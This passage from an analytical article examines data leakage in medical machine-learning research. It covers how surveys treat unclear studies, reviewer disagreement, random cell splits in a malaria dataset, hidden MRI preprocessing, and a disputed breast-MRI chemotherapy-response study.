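Suppose reviewers read *N* studies, find leakage in *L* of them and cannot tell for *U* others. If they report the unclear studies separately, the leakage rate is *L*/*N* and the question stays open for a share *U*/*N*. If they count the unclear studies as leaky, the rate is (*L* + *U*)/*N*. If they exclude them, it is *L*/(*N* − *U*).

Excluding the *U* unclear studies from all *N* gives a leakage rate of *L*/(*N* − *U*), where *L* is the number of studies known to have leakage. This is the true rate only if the unclear studies have leakage exactly as often as the rest. In that case, *U* × *L*/(*N* − *U*) of them are leaky, and adding these to *L* and dividing by *N* gives the same rate.

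Two surveys give enough detail to try all three treatments. The calculation below counts Bäckström's study as sound, so the survey by Wen and colleagues has 6 leaky studies, 10 unclear ones and 16 with no detected leakage. Racz and Csukly screened 95 papers containing 119 evaluations, each testing one procedure on one dataset. They found leakage in 74 evaluations, none in 25, and too little information to tell in 20.

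| Treatment of unclear studies | Alzheimer's MRI (Wen and colleagues) | Schizophrenia EEG (Racz and Csukly) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept apart | 19% leaky, 31% unclear | 62% leaky, 17% unclear |
| Excluded | 27% leaky (6 of 22) | 75% leaky (74 of 99) |
| Counted as leaky | 50% leaky (16 of 32) | 79% leaky (94 of 119) |

The reviewers' verdict on each paper is the same in every row. But the leakage rate in the Alzheimer's studies could be a fifth or a half, depending on a rule for counting unclear studies that a reader may never notice. The schizophrenia result depends less on this rule, since most evaluations have leakage under any of the three options. The difference between the top and bottom rows always equals the share of unclear studies, so if a survey omits this share, readers can't tell how much its headline rate depends on the counting rule.

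Exclusion can remove far more papers than this. Roberts and colleagues, in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), searched for models that diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 papers and preprints, of which 415 passed a first screening and 61 passed a second screening for quality (62 in the published version). According to VentureBeat's *major flaws found in machine learning for covid 19 diagnosis*, the team used the CLAIM checklist and a quality score for radiomics. CLAIM lists what a paper must report, so a well-conducted study could fail the screening because it was poorly documented.

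Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the models that passed their quality screening was of potential clinical use. Princeton University's running list of leakage surveys counts 16 of the 62 papers that passed, or 26%, as affected by leakage. That percentage leaves out the 353 papers that failed the screening. If none of those had leakage, the rate among all 415 would be 4%, and if all of them did, it would be 89%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 26% applies only to the best-documented 15% of the 415.

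### Do unclear studies score like sound ones?

Reported scores give some indication of whether unclear studies have leakage more often than others. In the survey by Young and colleagues, reported accuracy rises with the risk rating.

| Risk of leakage | Studies | Range of accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27 | 66–90% | 78.5% |
| Moderate (ambiguous description) | 11 | 85–96% | 91.3% |
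| High | 6 | 95–99% | 97.1% |

The lowest score among the 11 ambiguous studies was 85%, above the low-risk average. If authors omitted these details at random, the ambiguous studies should resemble a mixture of the other two groups, mostly the much larger low-risk one, and some should have scores in the sixties and seventies.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Young and colleagues pooled studies with different tasks and kinds of data, from brain scans to speech recordings, and some tasks are easier than others. The scores may also have influenced the labels, since a reviewer who sees 99% may read the methods more suspiciously than one who sees 75%, which would produce part of the gap.

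Thirteen studies in Wen and colleagues' table with no leakage detected report how well a network told Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. Their scores run from 76% to 91%. Of the nine unclear studies that report the same task, four scored between 85% and 91%, and the other five scored between 96% and 100%. The unclear studies may therefore include some that were done properly but described badly, and others whose results depend on a step left out of the paper. A score alone can't prove which kind a given study is.

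Racz and Csukly provide a check on the first weakness. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% for evaluations with leakage and 86% for those without, a gap of 11 points. Six of the papers they screened had run both a record-level and a patient-level split on the same data, giving seven direct comparisons. Accuracy in these averaged 99% with the record-level split and 88% with the patient-level split, also an 11-point gap. Differences in difficulty can't explain a gap within a single dataset, and because the two gaps are the same size, they probably don't explain much of the gap between the groups either. According to Racz and Csukly, none of these six papers attributed the difference to leakage.

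Unclear studies are therefore likely to have leakage more often than studies that reviewers can judge. If so, excluding them understates the rate of leakage, which is probably above 27% in Wen and colleagues' sample.

### When two teams read the same papers

All of these counts depend on reviewers agreeing about which papers are unclear. Yagis and colleagues sorted suspect brain-imaging studies into three tables, for clear leakage, potential leakage and insufficient information. Five of those papers also appear in the survey by Wen and colleagues.

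| Study | Wen and colleagues | Yagis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gunawardena and colleagues (2017) | Clear | Clear |
| Wang and colleagues (2017) | Clear | Clear |
| Farooq and colleagues (2017) | Clear | Potential |
| Wu and colleagues (2018) | Clear | Insufficient information |
| Hon and Khan (2017) | Unclear | Clear |

The two teams agreed on the labels for two of the five papers. Hon and Khan's paper was one of the three they disagreed on, and its published source code supported Yagis and colleagues' reading. For the other two, both teams presumably worked from the text.

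Neither team judged any of the five papers sound. They disagreed about whether the text establishes leakage ("clear") or only raises a suspicion of it ("unclear"). Using the labels from Yagis and colleagues in the larger survey would change three of the five labels, but the changes largely cancel out, so the survey's totals would go from 6 clear and 10 unclear to 5 clear and 11 unclear. Similar percentages in two surveys are therefore weak evidence that their authors would agree about any particular paper.

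Even one team can find it hard to classify papers consistently. In their tables, Yagis and colleagues use the summary "split by MRI slices" for papers under all three headings. Two papers have the same entry, a 4:1 division into training and test data by MRI slices, yet one is in the table for clear leakage and the other in the table for potential leakage. The full texts may have justified the difference, but the phrase is ambiguous, since it could describe a random division of slices or a division of people with the slices counted afterwards.

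Surveys seldom measure this kind of disagreement. Young and colleagues report the agreement between two reviewers as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their values of 0.89 and 0.93 are very high, but they measure agreement on whether a paper belonged in the survey, not on its risk rating, which is a harder judgement.

### Is the problem shrinking?

Young and colleagues report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, and they attribute the fall to growing awareness of leakage. But the earlier figure is based on only three studies, two of them high-risk, and its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%.

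The 9.5% fits 2 high-risk studies out of 21. Since the survey has six high-risk studies, the remaining two must be among the other 20 papers (10%), which date from 2020–2021 apart from one from 2024. The rate of high-risk studies stayed at about one in ten from 2020 onwards, so the entire decline depends on three early papers. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the difference between two out of three and two out of 21.

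The share of studies with a patient-level split also rose, from 1 of 3 (33.3%) to 15 of 21 (71.4%). If the studies with such a split are the ones Young and colleagues rated low risk, the share among the papers in between was 11 of 20 (55%). With groups of about 20 papers, a rise from 55% to 71% could easily be chance.

Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, give the most favourable picture. They reviewed 91 studies published in 2025 that applied machine learning to MRI or CT images relevant to neurosurgery, and rated 85 (93.4%) as low risk for leakage. They rated two as moderate risk, three as unclear and one as high or potentially unclear.

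Their search probably contributed to this result. It included only papers that matched at least one of five terms: "bias", "external validation", "generalizability", "reproducibility" or "data leakage". Authors who use these words are likely to have thought about how to test a model. "Bias" is common enough to let in some other papers, but the search still favours careful ones. They also report a marked increase in external testing, from 6–10% of studies in earlier reviews to 75.8% in theirs. This is hard to interpret, because a search that includes "external validation" as a term will produce some increase by itself.

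Sulaimanov and colleagues rated a study low risk when its authors had clearly separated the training, tuning and test data by patient or by centre. A study could get this rating even if its authors did not report whether feature selection came before the split or how often they had consulted the test set. Sulaimanov and colleagues acknowledge that they judged the reported methods without verifying them, and they advise caution about the large share of low-risk studies. They also found that none of the 91 papers fully followed the reporting checklists.

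Their result is good evidence that many recent authors, at least among those who discuss these problems, now state that they split by patient. It is weaker evidence about leakage in 2025 as a whole.

### Surveys from other specialties

Other recent surveys are much less encouraging, even about whether studies split their data by patient or by image. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (Hashim, Gismalla and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 publications on models that detect or measure the loss of bone around teeth. Only four explicitly confirmed that no patient had images on both sides of the split. The other 12 either split by image or did not state the unit, and the review does not give separate counts for the two groups.

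The omission is serious here because a full set of dental X-rays contains 14 to 20 images per patient. If a dataset includes such sets and its images are split 80/20 at random, practically every test image from these sets would come from a patient whose other images were used in training. Hashim and colleagues rated the evidence on detecting bone loss as very low in certainty, partly because of image-level splitting.

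The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* found that most of its included studies did not explicitly report a patient-level split. It advises readers to distrust scores calculated per image or per patch (a small square cut from a larger image, such as a microscope slide) unless they can confirm that the data were grouped by patient. Brookshire and colleagues treated this omission similarly, but they labeled the papers instead of warning readers.

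In Alzheimer's research, *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that about 31% of the reviewed studies cut scans into slices or patches. Among those that fed these to image-recognition networks, few reported whether they had kept all of each person's images in the same split. Young and colleagues, who also reviewed Alzheimer's studies, confirmed a patient-level split in 61% of their sample. The two results are compatible because Young and colleagues had already excluded papers with too little detail, and because a study that uses whole scans and one visit per person can't divide a person's images between training and test sets.

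The share of unclear studies also depends on how specific the reviewers' questions are. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* reports answers to two questions about nearly the same set of papers. When asked about potential sources of leakage, reviewers answered "unclear" for 8 of 45 papers (17.8%) and "none" for 12. When asked whether the test set was untouched, they answered "unclear" about twice as often, for the 37.2% already mentioned. Reviewers can answer the first question as soon as they see one fault, but the second requires a particular fact that many authors omit.

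Wen and colleagues found 31% of the studies in their survey unclear, but that figure also depends on which questions they asked. If they had included the choice of network architecture, most of the 32 studies would have been unclear on at least one point.

### Why the known cases are a lower bound

Kapoor and Narayanan describe their count of 294 affected papers as a lower bound for two reasons. Different fields use different names for the same errors, which made a systematic search difficult, so they collected the reviews they could find and did not claim a representative sample. Most of the reviewers had also read only the papers, not the code or data, which may contain further errors.

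Their later total of 648 papers has the same limits. Somewhat under half of those papers come from medicine and neuroimaging, and 156 come from a single review of legal research. Among the medical reviews that give both the number of papers reviewed and the number with errors, the share with errors runs from 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers (15%) to 21 of 24 papers in one review listed under medicine (88%). The list has no column for papers that the reviewers couldn't judge, so it shows how many cases reviewers have identified but not the rate for medical machine learning as a whole.

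Surveys based only on the text of papers can miss leakage even when they handle unclear studies well. Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code behind the four flawed papers on civil war and found that readers could not have caught any of the errors from the papers alone. A careful reviewer using only the text might have put all four under "none detected", and some of the 16 Alzheimer's studies with that label could hide similar errors. The true share of leaky studies could therefore be higher than the 50% obtained by counting every unclear study as leaky.

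## Why do authors leave the details out?

Surveys have asked researchers why they don't share their code, but there is little direct evidence on why they leave steps out of a methods section. Two causes are well documented. Authors copy the customary way of using a dataset, and public data can arrive already processed in ways that nobody described. There is indirect evidence that authors keep poor records, that many don't know which steps can cause leakage, and that high scores bring rewards. Other explanations are plausible but untested. The order of operations may get lost when authors summarise code in a methods section, the double meaning of "validation" may hide the tuning step, and authors may cut details to meet journals' length limits.

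### The malaria dataset and its customary split

Much of the research on recognising malaria in blood cells uses one public image collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its creators, Rajaraman, Antani and colleagues, describe it in *Pre-trained convolutional neural networks as feature extractors toward improved malaria parasite detection* (2018). They photographed stained blood smears from 150 infected and 50 healthy people at a hospital in Chittagong, Bangladesh. Their software cut the photographs into 27,558 images of single red blood cells, about 138 per person, and half of the cells contain parasites. Cells from one slide share staining, lighting and focus.

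Researchers usually test a model on this collection by dividing the cells at random into training and test sets. Kunwar and Dangol (2026) checked such a split in *Towards Transparent Diagnostics* and found that all 200 patients had cells in both sets.

The dataset's creators did not start the custom. Rajaraman and colleagues kept each patient's cells together in cross-validation and reached 95.9% accuracy. They also reported 98.6% with cells divided at random, because they could find no earlier patient-level results to compare with. In *Performance evaluation of deep neural ensembles toward malaria parasite detection*, Rajaraman, Jaeger and Antani (2019) again split by patient and said they did so to prevent data leakage.

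*MalariaNet* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the inflation again with a small network designed for cheap microcontrollers. Its accuracy was 97.06% with a random split of cells and 95.61% when all the cells from a slide stayed on the same side of the split, a difference of 1.45 points. Accuracy varied by about a point between random seeds, so this gap alone is weak evidence. All eight networks tested scored lower with the slide-level split, by 0.25 to 1.45 points, though the results aren't independent because they share the same slides.

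These gaps are much smaller than the 27 to 47 points measured for brain scans and EEG. A likely reason is that an infected patient's slide contains both parasitised and healthy cells, so recognising the slide doesn't reveal the label, much as recognising a patient didn't reveal a seizure. Only the 50 healthy patients have cells of a single class.

The inflation was still large enough to change the paper's conclusions. Hou and colleagues had retrained their network with individual components removed, a standard way to show that each part of a design is useful. With the random split, each component seemed to add 0.37 to 0.78 points. With the slide-level split, no difference exceeded 0.25 points, and two of the simplified networks did slightly better than the full one.

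Avoiding the leak takes almost no work, because the start of every filename identifies the case the cell came from. *EMFE* (Al Kafi, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) also used official NIH files that match images to patients, and the filenames agreed with them for all 27,558 images. Yet *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* (Dehbi, Hamou and colleagues, 2026) divided the same images at random, on the grounds that the public release has no patient identifiers. The paper disclosed this limitation clearly, but the reason it gave was mistaken. It also cites both papers in which the dataset's creators split by patient, but it did not use their method.

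Hou and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had measured this inflation before, although Rajaraman and colleagues had published both scores eight years earlier. Hou and colleagues also used the random split in the first version of their study, and Al Kafi and colleagues used it in their preliminary work. Both teams disclosed this themselves, which suggests that they had followed the custom without seeing the problem and were not hiding it.

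A custom like this also encourages omission. If everyone in a field shuffles the cells, "an 80/10/10 split" looks like a complete description, and the author has no obvious reason to say what was shuffled. Al Kafi and colleagues note that many malaria studies based on hand-designed features do not report whether they grouped the cells by patient. The custom may be starting to change, since Kunwar and Dangol cite *MalariaNet* and split by slide.

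### Processing that happened before the authors received the data

Authors can also be unaware of a step because someone else did it. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) showed how this happens in research on faster MRI scanning.

An MRI scanner measures how strongly each spatial frequency is present, which gives a grid of numbers called k-space. Software converts the grid into an image with a Fourier transform. Measuring the whole grid is slow, so researchers develop algorithms that reconstruct the image from part of it. To test one, they take a complete grid, discard most of the values, and compare the algorithm's image with the one from the full grid. Few public databases contain raw k-space, so researchers often download finished images and apply a Fourier transform to make an artificial grid.

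The finished images have already been processed in ways that make the test easier. Many scanners enlarge an image by surrounding the measured grid with zeros before converting it, often doubling its size by default. The real measurements then sit in the centre of the enlarged grid, where tests usually sample most densely, so the tests capture more of them than the researchers intended. In one demonstration by Shimron and colleagues, the test nominally kept 17% of the grid, equivalent to a sixfold faster scan. With doubling, it kept 24% or 38% of the real measurements, depending on the sampling pattern, so the true speed-up was only 4.1-fold or 2.6-fold.

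The second hidden step is JPEG compression, which databases use to save space. It discards fine detail, which makes the image easier to reconstruct. The usual error measures can't reveal either problem, because the reference image was processed the same way as the data.

To measure the effect, Shimron and colleagues applied the hidden preprocessing steps to raw knee scans and trained three kinds of reconstruction algorithm on each version. Doubling the grid lowered the measured error by 26% to 42%, although the algorithms were no better. The abstract gives 48% as the largest artificial improvement, but the detailed results for the heaviest JPEG compression range from 15% to 67%. Networks trained on processed data also did up to 47% worse on unprocessed data, which is what a real scanner supplies.

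The inflation here arises because the test data are easier than the data a scanner would produce, not because test records reach the training set, so a correct split by patient would not remove it. Authors could not have reported the processing if the database never described it, but they could sometimes have detected it. Zero-padding leaves a visible border in k-space, and Shimron and colleagues found signs of one in images from public databases. They advise authors to look for such borders, crop them out and report the processing, and they ask database curators to describe every step.

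The experiments show the mechanism and the size of its effect, but not how often it affects published work. Shimron and colleagues argue that it may be common because scanners pad data by default and because the team kept finding padded data when reviewing papers. They also note that 73.3% of websites contain JPEG images, but this is weak evidence about medical databases.

### Steps that nobody recorded

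Wen and colleagues found that most Alzheimer's studies do not describe how the researchers chose the network's architecture. One reason may be that the researchers kept no record of how they chose it. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) explain in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that researchers commonly train many versions of a model with different settings and present the best one. They often do this informally, changing a setting, looking at the score, and then changing another. Unless the team logs every trial, nobody can later count the trials or reconstruct which data guided the choice.

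Surveys of code sharing support the idea that poor records are common, though none of those below concerns medical machine learning. *Care to share*, an experiment in the social sciences, asked authors for their analysis code and then asked those who had not sent it why. Twenty-three had never made any permanent code, 20 had lost access to it (mostly after changing institution), 16 had hardware problems, 15 could not find it, 12 lacked time, and only four objected to sharing on principle. Four is probably an underestimate, since some people may say a file is lost rather than refuse, but the other answers are unlikely to all be disguised refusals.

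Authors who share code often don't use tools that would preserve the order of operations. In *Exploratory Insights into Barriers and Open Practices for Computational Reproducibility*, 42 of the 74 respondents who had shared code never used automation tools such as workflow software, which runs the steps of an analysis in a fixed, recorded sequence. One respondent who wrote commented scripts felt they needed to do more with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code and could preserve some of the history of model selection.

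Even with complete code, authors have to condense hundreds of lines into a few sentences, and the order of operations is easily lost. For example, a paper might say that images were "normalised, augmented and divided 80/20" without making clear whether the split came first. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, suggests that attempts to rebuild a published method may fail because the authors explained it too briefly, omitted small but important details, or described something different from their code. These are possible explanations rather than measured causes, and learning how often the summary is at fault would require comparing many papers with their code.

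There is better evidence that researchers withhold code for lack of time. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) attributes the scarcity of shared code partly to pressure to publish quickly. In *A survey of researchers’ code sharing and code reuse practices*, most respondents spent more than a day preparing code for release. In *Use of reproducible research practices in public health*, public health analysts named lack of time more often than any other barrier to releasing data or code except privacy. The barrier they chose least often was fear that others would find errors, though people may be reluctant to admit to that.

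But a lack of time can't explain why a paper omits the unit of the split, because "by patient" is two words. Length limits are a poor explanation for the same reason. They could explain why a paper leaves out the history of fifty trial models, which might fill a page, but most of the five facts take only a sentence each.

### Authors who do not know that a step can leak

Researchers who think a step is harmless have no reason to report when they did it. This is hard to prove from published papers, since an omission doesn't show what its author knew. The clearest signs come from researchers who had the evidence, such as those behind the six schizophrenia papers in Racz and Csukly's survey, who ran both kinds of split but did not attribute the gap in results to leakage.

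A person can know about leakage and still miss some kinds of it. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten engineers at a car manufacturer who worked on systems that interpret camera and sensor data. Asked to define leakage, the engineers generally described the same or very similar data appearing in both training and evaluation. That definition covers shared patients and duplicates, but it doesn't obviously cover selecting features on the whole dataset or choosing a model by its test score, since neither requires a record to appear in both sets. Babu and colleagues also found that prevention depended mostly on experience and shared knowledge. Ten people at one company can't represent medical researchers, but a medical team whose members all held this definition could split its data by patient, report that, and see nothing else worth mentioning.

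Arp and colleagues found similar gaps among experienced researchers in computer security. They checked 30 papers from leading conferences for ten common machine learning errors, and every paper had at least three. They observed that researchers often break the separation between training and test data unintentionally during preprocessing, for instance by computing word frequencies across the entire dataset.

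Even authors who understand leakage could leave out a step without noticing, because "validation" has two meanings. Dehbi and colleagues use both in one abstract, first for the data used to choose a threshold and later for a test at other hospitals, but they explain their procedure well enough that this does no harm. Kunwar and Dangol are less clear. They divide the slides into 160 for training and 40 for testing, and describe no third set. Yet they plot "validation accuracy" during training, and in some experiments they stopped training early, which requires a score to monitor. The test set guided model selection if that score came from the 40 test slides, but not if it came from training slides they had set aside. The word "validation" makes this gap easy to miss, but one example can't show how often the ambiguity causes an omission.

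### Rewards for high scores

A sound test usually gives a lower score, and authors have to publish that score beside inflated ones. In the first malaria paper, Rajaraman and colleagues compared their results with four earlier deep-learning studies that had not tested at the patient level and reported accuracies from 96.3% to 98.1%. Their own accuracy was 98.6% at the cell level, higher than all four, but 95.9% at the patient level, lower than all four. A team that reported only the patient-level score would have appeared to make no progress.

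Leakage can also create the small improvements that authors use to justify a new design. Hou and colleagues' network appeared to match one with about 100 times as many parameters under the random split, but was about a point behind under the slide-level split. Shimron and colleagues describe the same pressure to show improvements in MRI research, where a careful team that can't match an inflated speed-up on real data may find its work harder to publish.

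Kapoor and Narayanan add that findings that fail to replicate tend to attract more citations than those that hold up, and they warn of a feedback loop in which inflated results raise expectations for the next paper. Wen and colleagues' Alzheimer's survey allows a small check, because it recorded how often other authors had cited each study by January 2020. The median is 24 citations for the ten studies whose methods were too unclear to judge, 12 for the 16 with no leakage detected (counting Bäckström's demonstration as sound), and 9.5 for the six with clear leakage. The unclear studies and those with no leakage detected are of similar age, so the difference between them doesn't simply reflect how long they had to gather citations. The groups are too small to show that unclear methods lead to more citations, and none of this shows that authors left details out on purpose.

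## Why can reviewers and readers not find the error?

Most people who judge a published model have only the paper's text. If that text fits both a sound procedure and a leaky one, closer reading can't show which was used, and the missing fact has to come from the authors, their code or a new experiment. Joren Brunekreef, who described the breast MRI study with 22 slices per patient mentioned earlier, asked the study's authors how they had split their data. When they didn't answer, he ran his own experiment.

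### One sentence about the split

Many breast cancer patients have chemotherapy before surgery. The tumour disappears in some, while others suffer the side effects for no benefit, so doctors want to predict who will respond. Ha, Chin and colleagues (2018), in *Prior to Initiation of Chemotherapy, Can We Predict Breast Tumor Response?*, trained a network to do this from an MRI scan taken before treatment. They had scans of 141 patients treated at one institution. The cancer had disappeared in 46, responded partly in 57, and either not responded or grown in 38. The network sorted slices of the tumours into these three groups with 88% accuracy and an AUC of 0.98, meaning it would score a responder's slice above a non-responder's in 98 of 100 random pairs.

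Brunekreef came across this result in 2023 while working on a review of AI for breast MRI, and thought it too good to be true. Response to chemotherapy depends on many factors, and he would not expect one scan to capture them all. The largest study he had found, with 536 patients, did not reach an AUC of 0.8 from images alone. Ha and colleagues had themselves cited an earlier network with an AUC of 0.77 on 166 patients, but they presented their higher accuracy as an advance on it.

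Their description of the split begins, "The data was divided into 80% validation and 20% test." They then divided the 80% into five parts for cross-validation and tested each of the five models on the other 20%. "Validation" seems to mean the training and tuning data together, and "the data" could mean patients or slices. If it meant slices, about 140 of the 141 patients would have had slices in both the 80% and the 20%.

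Ha and colleagues acknowledged that their small dataset might have led to overfitting and listed their precautions, such as augmentation and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. A reviewer might have found this reassuring. But these precautions do not prevent one patient's slices from ending up in both the training and test sets. When that happens, a network that memorises its training data gets a higher test score.

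One table in the paper shows how many test slices from each group the network assigned to each of the three groups, averaged over five rounds. The nine averages add up to 621.4, exactly a fifth of the 3,107 slices. If the team had tested all five models on the same held-out slices, as the text describes, the total would be a whole number. The fraction fits five-fold cross-validation, in which five different test sets together cover every slice once. Readers can't tell from this total whether the team split the data by slice or by patient, because folds made of whole patients would also average 621.4 slices.

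The spread of the scores is more informative. Ha and colleagues reported an accuracy of 87.7% ± 0.6%. Suppose the five test sets held different patients, about 28 in each, and the network was usually right or wrong about all of a patient's slices together. Chance alone would then spread the five accuracies with a standard deviation of about

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 28) ≈ 0.06,

or six points. If the slices behaved like 621 independent cases, the same formula gives 1.3 points, which is much closer to the reported figure.

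Members of the same group later ran a similar study and described it more clearly. Liu, Mutasa and colleagues (2020), in *A novel CNN algorithm for pathological complete response prediction*, used public scans of 131 patients from nine institutions and reported that each fold had 105 patients for training and 26 for testing. Their accuracy was 72.5%, and its standard deviation of 8.4 points was about what the formula predicts for 26 patients.

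The small spread in the 2018 paper therefore suggests a slice-level split, but only if the five test sets were different, because five similar models tested on the same slices would also get similar scores. The table implies that the test sets were different, but the text contradicts this.

There is also evidence that the team split the data by patient. The radiology news site AuntMinnie described what appears to be an earlier presentation of the same work, with 142 patients and 86% accuracy, and reported that 80% of the 142 cases were randomly assigned to the training set. But this is a journalist's paraphrase, and the team may have changed the procedure before publishing, so the public record doesn't show for certain how the published study split its data.

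### Asking the authors and the journal

Brunekreef posted a comment in September 2023 on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. The site indicated that it had the first author's email address, so the author should have received a notification. After several weeks without a reply, Brunekreef emailed the author in late November to ask how the team had split the data. He wrote again about two weeks later, saying he might ask the journal to put him in touch with the team or to provide the raw data.

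On 11 December he wrote to the editors of the *Journal of Digital Imaging*. The editor-in-chief soon replied that the board would investigate. The editors later told him that they would leave the paper as it was, but that he could submit a letter. His account, *reporting concerns on data leakage*, gives no reason for their decision, and the editors may have learned something from the authors that they did not share with him.

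The journal published the letter on 30 April 2024, more than seven months after the PubPeer comment. By then, other authors had cited the original paper 125 times. In *Letter to the Editor Regarding Article “Prior to Initiation of Chemotherapy”*, Brunekreef (2024) presents the slice-level split as a conjecture and invites the authors to clarify. Making the letter free to read would have cost him $4,390, so it was published behind a paywall and he described the case on his own website. A doctor who finds the 2018 paper can easily miss both the letter and the website. Ha and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

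Their silence is weak evidence of a mistake, because they may no longer know the answer. Brunekreef asked about work published five years earlier, and many researchers in the code-sharing survey described in the previous section had lost their files by the time someone asked for them.

Letters remain a common way to raise such questions. In *On patient-level splitting, contrast-free claims and unsupported comparators*, Galassi (2026) questioned a study that classified multiple sclerosis lesions from MRI. The *Polish Journal of Radiology* accepted the letter two weeks after submission and published it three months later. Other readers can learn of the doubt from a letter, but it doesn't oblige anyone to resolve it.

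### What the replication shows

Brunekreef's colleagues advised him to strengthen his case with an experiment. He did not have the original scans, so he used a public breast MRI collection from Duke University. It contains 922 patients, of whom 282 met his criteria, which included a known response to chemotherapy. The cancer had disappeared completely in 61 of them and remained in the other 221. The scans of all 282 patients gave 9,332 slices that showed tumour, about 33 per patient.

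He trained a standard image-recognition network twice to predict which patients had a complete response. With a patient-level split, its accuracy was 69% and its AUC was 0.42. With a slice-level split, which would put slices from practically every patient in both the training and test sets, its accuracy was 97% and its AUC was 0.99.

The patient-level result is no better than guessing. Since 78% of the patients still had cancer after treatment, a model that always predicted remaining cancer would have been right more often than the network. An AUC below 0.5 can occur by chance because the test set had only about 56 patients, of whom about 12 would be complete responders. With numbers that small, the AUC of a model that guesses typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.09.

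The experiment shows that a slice-level split is enough to produce an AUC like the one Ha and colleagues reported, even when the network has learned nothing that applies to new patients. It doesn't show that they split their data this way. Brunekreef used different scans, a different network and two outcome groups instead of three, and he says he has no hard evidence of what happened. The experiment also doesn't show that the task is impossible, since he tried only one network on one split of 282 patients.

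Later results make the 0.98 harder to believe. The 2020 study by Liu and colleagues, which counted its folds in patients, had an AUC of 0.72. They cited the 2018 paper's 88% accuracy but didn't discuss why their own was lower. The drop can't be attributed to the split alone, because the hospitals, the network and the number of outcome groups also changed.

*The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, run as an international contest. Teams trained their models on public scans from 1,506 patients in the United States, including a set from the Duke collection, and submitted the models as code. The organisers ran the code on private scans from 516 patients from Spain, Poland and Lithuania. Each team could enter this final test only once, so nobody could tune a model on the test patients or choose the best of several scores.

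Fourteen teams entered the part of the contest on predicting complete response, and only one did significantly better than random guessing. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on responders and on non-responders) was 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

This was a harder test than predicting the response of new patients at the same hospital. The contest also rewarded models that performed evenly across age groups and other categories, so some teams may have given up accuracy for that. Even so, it is difficult to see how a network trained on about 113 patients could be nearly perfect on a task where models trained on 1,506 barely beat chance. Some kind of leakage is the most likely explanation for the 0.98, and a reasonable guess is that the authors split the data by slice.

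### When the code is available

Wen and colleagues also could not tell from the text of Hon and Khan's 2017 paper on Alzheimer's disease whether slices from one person had fallen on both sides of the split, or whether a step such as augmentation had come before splitting, so they marked the paper "unclear" on both counts. But Hon and Khan had released their source code, and Yagis and colleagues found that it supported a slice-level split.

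Yagis and colleagues trained networks on the same 200 people as Hon and Khan and matched their reported 96% accuracy only with a slice-level split. Brunekreef, using scans of other people, could show only that leakage might explain a score. For Hon and Khan's paper, the code and the rerun agree, leaving little doubt that the reported accuracy came from patients shared between the training and test sets. Readers could find the error because Hon and Khan released their code. Authors who made the same mistake and released nothing may still be listed as "unclear".

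Released code helps only if somebody reads it. Kapoor and Narayanan did so for the 12 papers on civil war mentioned earlier and found errors in four, all published in leading journals of political science or international relations. The same errors could occur in any table of records with missing values, including medical records.

In one of the four papers, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two later papers reused the resulting file and inherited the leak, much as MRI researchers inherit hidden processing from public databases. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the error in one of these two papers, the complex model's advantage over a simple one fell from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC. The fourth paper used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs.

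The phrase "missing values were imputed" sounds harmless but can cover very different procedures. In Sharma's experiments, filling gaps with the median of all the data barely changed the score, but in the papers with imputation errors, the way the gaps were filled accounted for most of the complex models' apparent superiority. A reader can't tell from the phrase which kind of case it is. The researchers who reused the file might not have known either, so asking them how they split their own data would not have exposed the problem.

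### What reviewers can catch

Reviewers have one advantage over later readers, because authors who want to be published have to answer their questions. Asking whether the data were divided by patient takes a minute, and Ha and colleagues would have had to reply before publication. But a reviewer has to notice that the information is missing, and an omission is easier to overlook than a false statement.

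According to Kapoor and Narayanan, journals often don't require authors to show reviewers any code or data. Even when reviewers have the code, they usually don't have time to run it and look for errors. They may also lack the expertise. To doubt the breast MRI result, a reader had to know enough about cancer to see that the score was implausible and enough about machine learning to see how shuffled slices could produce it. A radiologist might accept "80% validation and 20% test" as a standard technical phrase, and a computer scientist might accept 0.98 as a good result on an unfamiliar problem. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that subtle leakage can get through review in fields where neither authors nor reviewers know machine learning.

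Inconsistencies in the 2018 paper suggest that its reviewers did not check the numbers closely. The text gives the network's sensitivity for the three response groups, meaning the share of each group's slices that it recognised, as 73.9%, 82.4% and 76.8%, but the counts in the table give 89%, 89% and 85%. The abstract dates the patient records from January 2009, and the methods section dates them from January 2005. These errors do not involve leakage, and a reader could have found them using only the paper and simple arithmetic.

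*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) measured how many errors reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, find when the errors are in the text. The researchers sent 607 reviewers three test papers, one after another, each with nine major and five minor errors inserted. On the first paper, the reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. Some then received training, either face to face or from a self-taught package, and the rest served as a control group. Training had only small effects, and the averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0.

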